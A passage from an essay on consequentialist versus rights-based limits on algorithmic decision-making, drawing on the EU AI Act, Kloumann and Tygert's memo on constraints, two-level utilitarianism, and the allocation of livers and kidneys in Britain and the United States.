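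The Forum also describes OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. After an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. The investigation also found outdated data, breaches of privacy law and a risk of discrimination. Apart from privacy, a consequentialist could share most of these complaints, and a more accurate tool might resolve them, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to judging people by predictions at all.

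Several of the bans depend partly on consequences. The law prohibits manipulative AI only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Police may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. They must first consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm that would result without it and the consequences of using it for people's rights. This resembles an expected-value calculation, but it applies only to the permitted purposes.

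*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A company whose system is not meant for such images still breaks the law if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The first ban depends on consent, so it applies even if the person depicted never finds out. A hedonist would see no direct harm to the person in that case and would have to base the ban on the risk of discovery or on wider effects.

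The Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it for the first time. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe:

- how they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
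- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints

The organisation then sends the results to a regulator. Article 27 does not set a level of risk at which the organisation must abandon the system, so the assessment is more like Ulrich's questions about boundaries than a constraint.

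This duty does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to begin in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems already on the market before the new date are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

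### One number or a set of prohibitions

Kloumann and Tygert recommend setting boundaries instead of relying on a single numerical objective, partly because people with different values can often accept the same rule for different reasons. A single objective requires them to agree on how much everything is worth. Kloumann and Tygert also think constraints usually affect results more than choices within them do. A doctor's practice, for example, depends more on regulations and the state of medicine than on the doctor's own decisions.

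They support their case with a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In their version, people first choose between $1 billion for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 billion, a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 billion and a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion. Most people take the certain $1 billion in the first choice and the chance of $2 billion in the second. Removing an 89 per cent chance of $1 billion from each option in the first choice gives the options in the second, so no way of valuing the prizes makes both of these preferences maximise expected value.

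The puzzle shows that people do not maximise expected value, but a hospital may still have reason to do so on their behalf. Kloumann and Tygert call their memo almost entirely descriptive.

Kloumann and Tygert cite a classic statistical result that bears more directly on objectives. Suppose an analyst estimates three or more unrelated quantities and measures success by the total squared error. Charles Stein and Willard James showed that, under standard assumptions, letting each estimate depend on the data for the others reduces the expected total. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that unrelated data should help. Although the expected total falls, the estimate of a particular quantity may get worse. If each quantity is a different patient's risk, accuracy may improve on average while getting worse for one patient, which recalls the objection that utilitarians ignore the separateness of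 persons.

Even with prohibitions in place, decision-makers still have to weigh outcomes. Kloumann and Tygert note that a doctor tries to bring many test results into normal ranges rather than maximise one health score. They add that controlling blood pressure may matter more than controlling blood fats, and that this order can change with the patient's risk of a stroke. Setting such priorities involves comparing harms. The doctor also needs some way to choose between treatments that all keep the patient within safe limits.

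A decision-maker can combine the two approaches by ruling out some options and then choosing the best of the rest. Kloumann and Tygert accept that a numerical objective may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. Their worry about too many people pushing at the boundaries also applies to a single capable AI agent, which can try thousands of ways around a ban.

### Consequentialist defences of constraints

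Rule consequentialists can defend strict rights by their results. Suppose officials consider 1,000 proposals to override someone's rights, of which only ten would do more good than harm. Their analysts approve nine of the ten, but also approve 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. If a justified override gains 100 units and an unjustified one loses 50, the approved overrides gain 900 units and lose 2,500. A ban without exceptions would have been better, although the analysts were right about 95 per cent of the proposals. If the officials have an interest in the answer, they will probably approve even more bad proposals.

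Strictly enforcing a rule can be justified even if breaking it is occasionally right. A consequentialist might think that an official should torture a suspect if nothing else would stop a nuclear bomb, and also that the law should punish every torturer. Someone who is sure that millions of lives are at stake should be willing to go to prison. The penalty would deter people who are less sure or have worse motives.

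The philosopher R. M. Hare developed a two-level view of this kind in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles and feel guilty about breaking them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to adopt and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could reason critically about every act. Real people lack the time, information and impartiality to do this, so they do better treating most of their principles as firm.

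A legislature could weigh the consequences of possible rules when it decides what an algorithm may do, and the software and its users would then keep to those limits. A computer can do more calculation than a person in the time available, but its results can still be wrong. Its objective may be a poor proxy, as medical spending was for illness, and it may have been trained on biased records.

Respecting a constraint can also harm people. If the court in the earlier example releases all 100 defendants, about 60 people will be assaulted, and they had a right to safety too. Deontologists reply that the court would be jailing the defendants itself but would only be failing to prevent the assaults. In 2005 the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that this distinction means little for governments, which choose between policies and are responsible for the results of each. But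 a government that was as responsible for the crimes it failed to prevent as for the harm it did itself would have reason to impose curfews and constant surveillance. A consequentialist would reject these measures only if they did more harm than good.

### How much these replies concede

The replies give a consequentialist reasons to support firm rights, but those rights then depend on how often officials make mistakes. If the analysts wrongly approved only 1 per cent of the harmful proposals, officials would gain 900 units and lose about 500, and the ban would no longer be worth keeping. A consequentialist might still keep it because of the fear and distrust that overrides cause, but those effects can also shrink. Someone who believes in rights for their own sake will think the man in jail has the same complaint however good the analysts are.

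Bernard Williams doubted that people could keep the two levels separate. An official who sees a right only as a useful device will be tempted to drop it whenever it does not seem useful. If ordinary people follow the rules while an elite knows the real reasons for them, critics call the result "government house utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Williams thought the theory would end up implying that nobody should believe in it.

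That would not make the theory false. If a demon threatened to torture everyone forever unless people adopted a mistaken morality, nearly any moral theory would imply that they should adopt it. The two-level view also does not require secrecy, since a parliament can say openly that it bans something because officials would misjudge the exceptions.

These answers defend consequentialism as a standard of rightness but limit its role in making decisions. An institution that accepts them should use consequentialist reasoning mainly to choose and revise the rules, and should not let software override rights whenever its welfare function gives a higher total. The two sides still disagree about what to do when strong evidence shows that an exception would help. A rule consequentialist would consider rewriting the rule, while a deontologist may say that the evidence is irrelevant.

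### Desert and special ties

Some patients in the liver scheme thought it should matter whether drinking had caused an illness, but a maximising rule gives the cause no weight in itself. Critics of the patients' view reply that addiction depends partly on genes and upbringing, and that hospitals do not give injured skiers lower priority.

People also have special ties to their families and communities. Narayanan and colleagues point out that some donors would prefer to help someone in their own community, which a utilitarian would call geographic discrimination. Most people admire a mother who gives a kidney to her own child, even if a stranger would gain more years of life from it.

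Consequentialists can allow such ties to count when doing so has good results. Suppose 1,000 donors provide organs that add ten years of life each. If letting donors favour their own region attracted 1,200 donors but reduced the average gain to nine years, the total would rise from 10,000 to 10,800 life-years. The same argument would support letting donors insist on recipients of a particular race, if this produced enough extra organs. In 1998 a British hospital accepted organs from a donor whose family had demanded White recipients. An official inquiry later condemned conditions of this kind. So ties need limits too, and if we set those limits by adding up life-years, they may not fall where most people would put them.

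### Whether automation favours utilitarianism

Narayanan and colleagues claim that automation has favoured utilitarianism because it is easier to calculate than its rivals. Taken literally, this is doubtful. A queue needs only dates and a lottery only random numbers, so both are easier to compute than how long a patient would live with and without a particular liver. Software can also reward past conduct, as the American kidney system does by giving priority to people who have donated an organ. To remedy the liver score, Narayanan and colleagues suggest, among other things, adjusting it so that recipients' ages match what society thinks right, which would also build in a non-utilitarian aim.

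Their political explanation is more convincing. No committee wants to decide how large a penalty a patient should get for drinking, because any figure would meet fierce objections. A formula based on survival data looks neutral, so officials can agree on it without a long moral argument. The five-year limit in the liver score fits this account. Its developers chose it because of the data they had, but it had large effects on who received a liver.

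The liver scheme is only one case, however, and Narayanan and colleagues do not compare automated institutions with similar ones that relied on staff. Health economists were already using quality-adjusted life years in the 1970s, long before most hospitals had predictive software, so automation cannot be the only reason such thinking spread. Automation can also help critics because the criteria have to be written down. Narayanan and colleagues accept that this lets people debate the criteria, which was harder when individual doctors chose patients without much formal reasoning.

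### Who may choose the objective

If a health ministry found the correct weights for years of life, fairness and waiting time and applied them in secret, patients could still object that nobody had asked them. Someone could likewise object to a stranger who managed their savings without permission, even if the investments did well. On this view, whoever chooses an evaluation function needs the authority to do so, even if the function is accurate.

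Many consequentialists value public participation for its effects. Patients know things about their illness that planners do not, and people may be more willing to accept rules they helped write. But if participation matters only for its effects, a ministry that could get the same results without it would have no reason to consult anyone. Participation also cannot replace rights, since a majority might vote to jail a minority based on a risk score.

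Narayanan and colleagues want the public to debate the moral framework, not only comment on particular systems. That would be fairer than leaving the choice to specialists, but harder to organise. Few voters will study organ allocation, and a general vote for "the most benefit" would not settle whether benefit means five years of survival or a whole lifetime.

### Rewriting the American kidney rules

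David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the United States spent about a decade rewriting its rules for allocating kidneys from dead donors. The old rules relied heavily on waiting time, so a kidney that might have lasted for decades could go to a patient with only a few years to live. Planners first proposed giving considerable weight to the years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. Patients and doctors objected that this would give older people too little chance of a kidney. A later plan would have matched most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but officials warned that it might break the law against age discrimination.

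The rules that took effect in December 2014 were a compromise. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of patients expected to live longest after a transplant, while waiting time still counts heavily for the rest. The network that runs the system also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list later. This helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them, many of whom were Black. Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys also got higher priority.

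Participation therefore changed the system's goals as well as its details. Narayanan and colleagues say that participation uncovered flaws the developers had not anticipated and made the final system more legitimate. In Britain, by contrast, planners kept the liver score's five-year limit despite a patient group's warning.

The American process was also slow, and Narayanan and colleagues note that a far worse system stayed in place throughout. The network's simulations predicted that the new rules would add a little over 8,000 years of life annually. If a faster process could have produced the same rules five years earlier, patients lost roughly 40,000 years of life to the delay. That estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulations, and it assumes that people could have found and settled their disagreements in half the time.

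The long process also missed a serious fault. Many hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their getting a place on the list. The network did not ban the formula until 2022, and in 2023 it began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of patients the formula had affected.

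Planners might have reduced the harm from delay by introducing the changes separately. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis did not depend on how much weight to give future years of life, so the network could have made that change while the debate over weighting continued.
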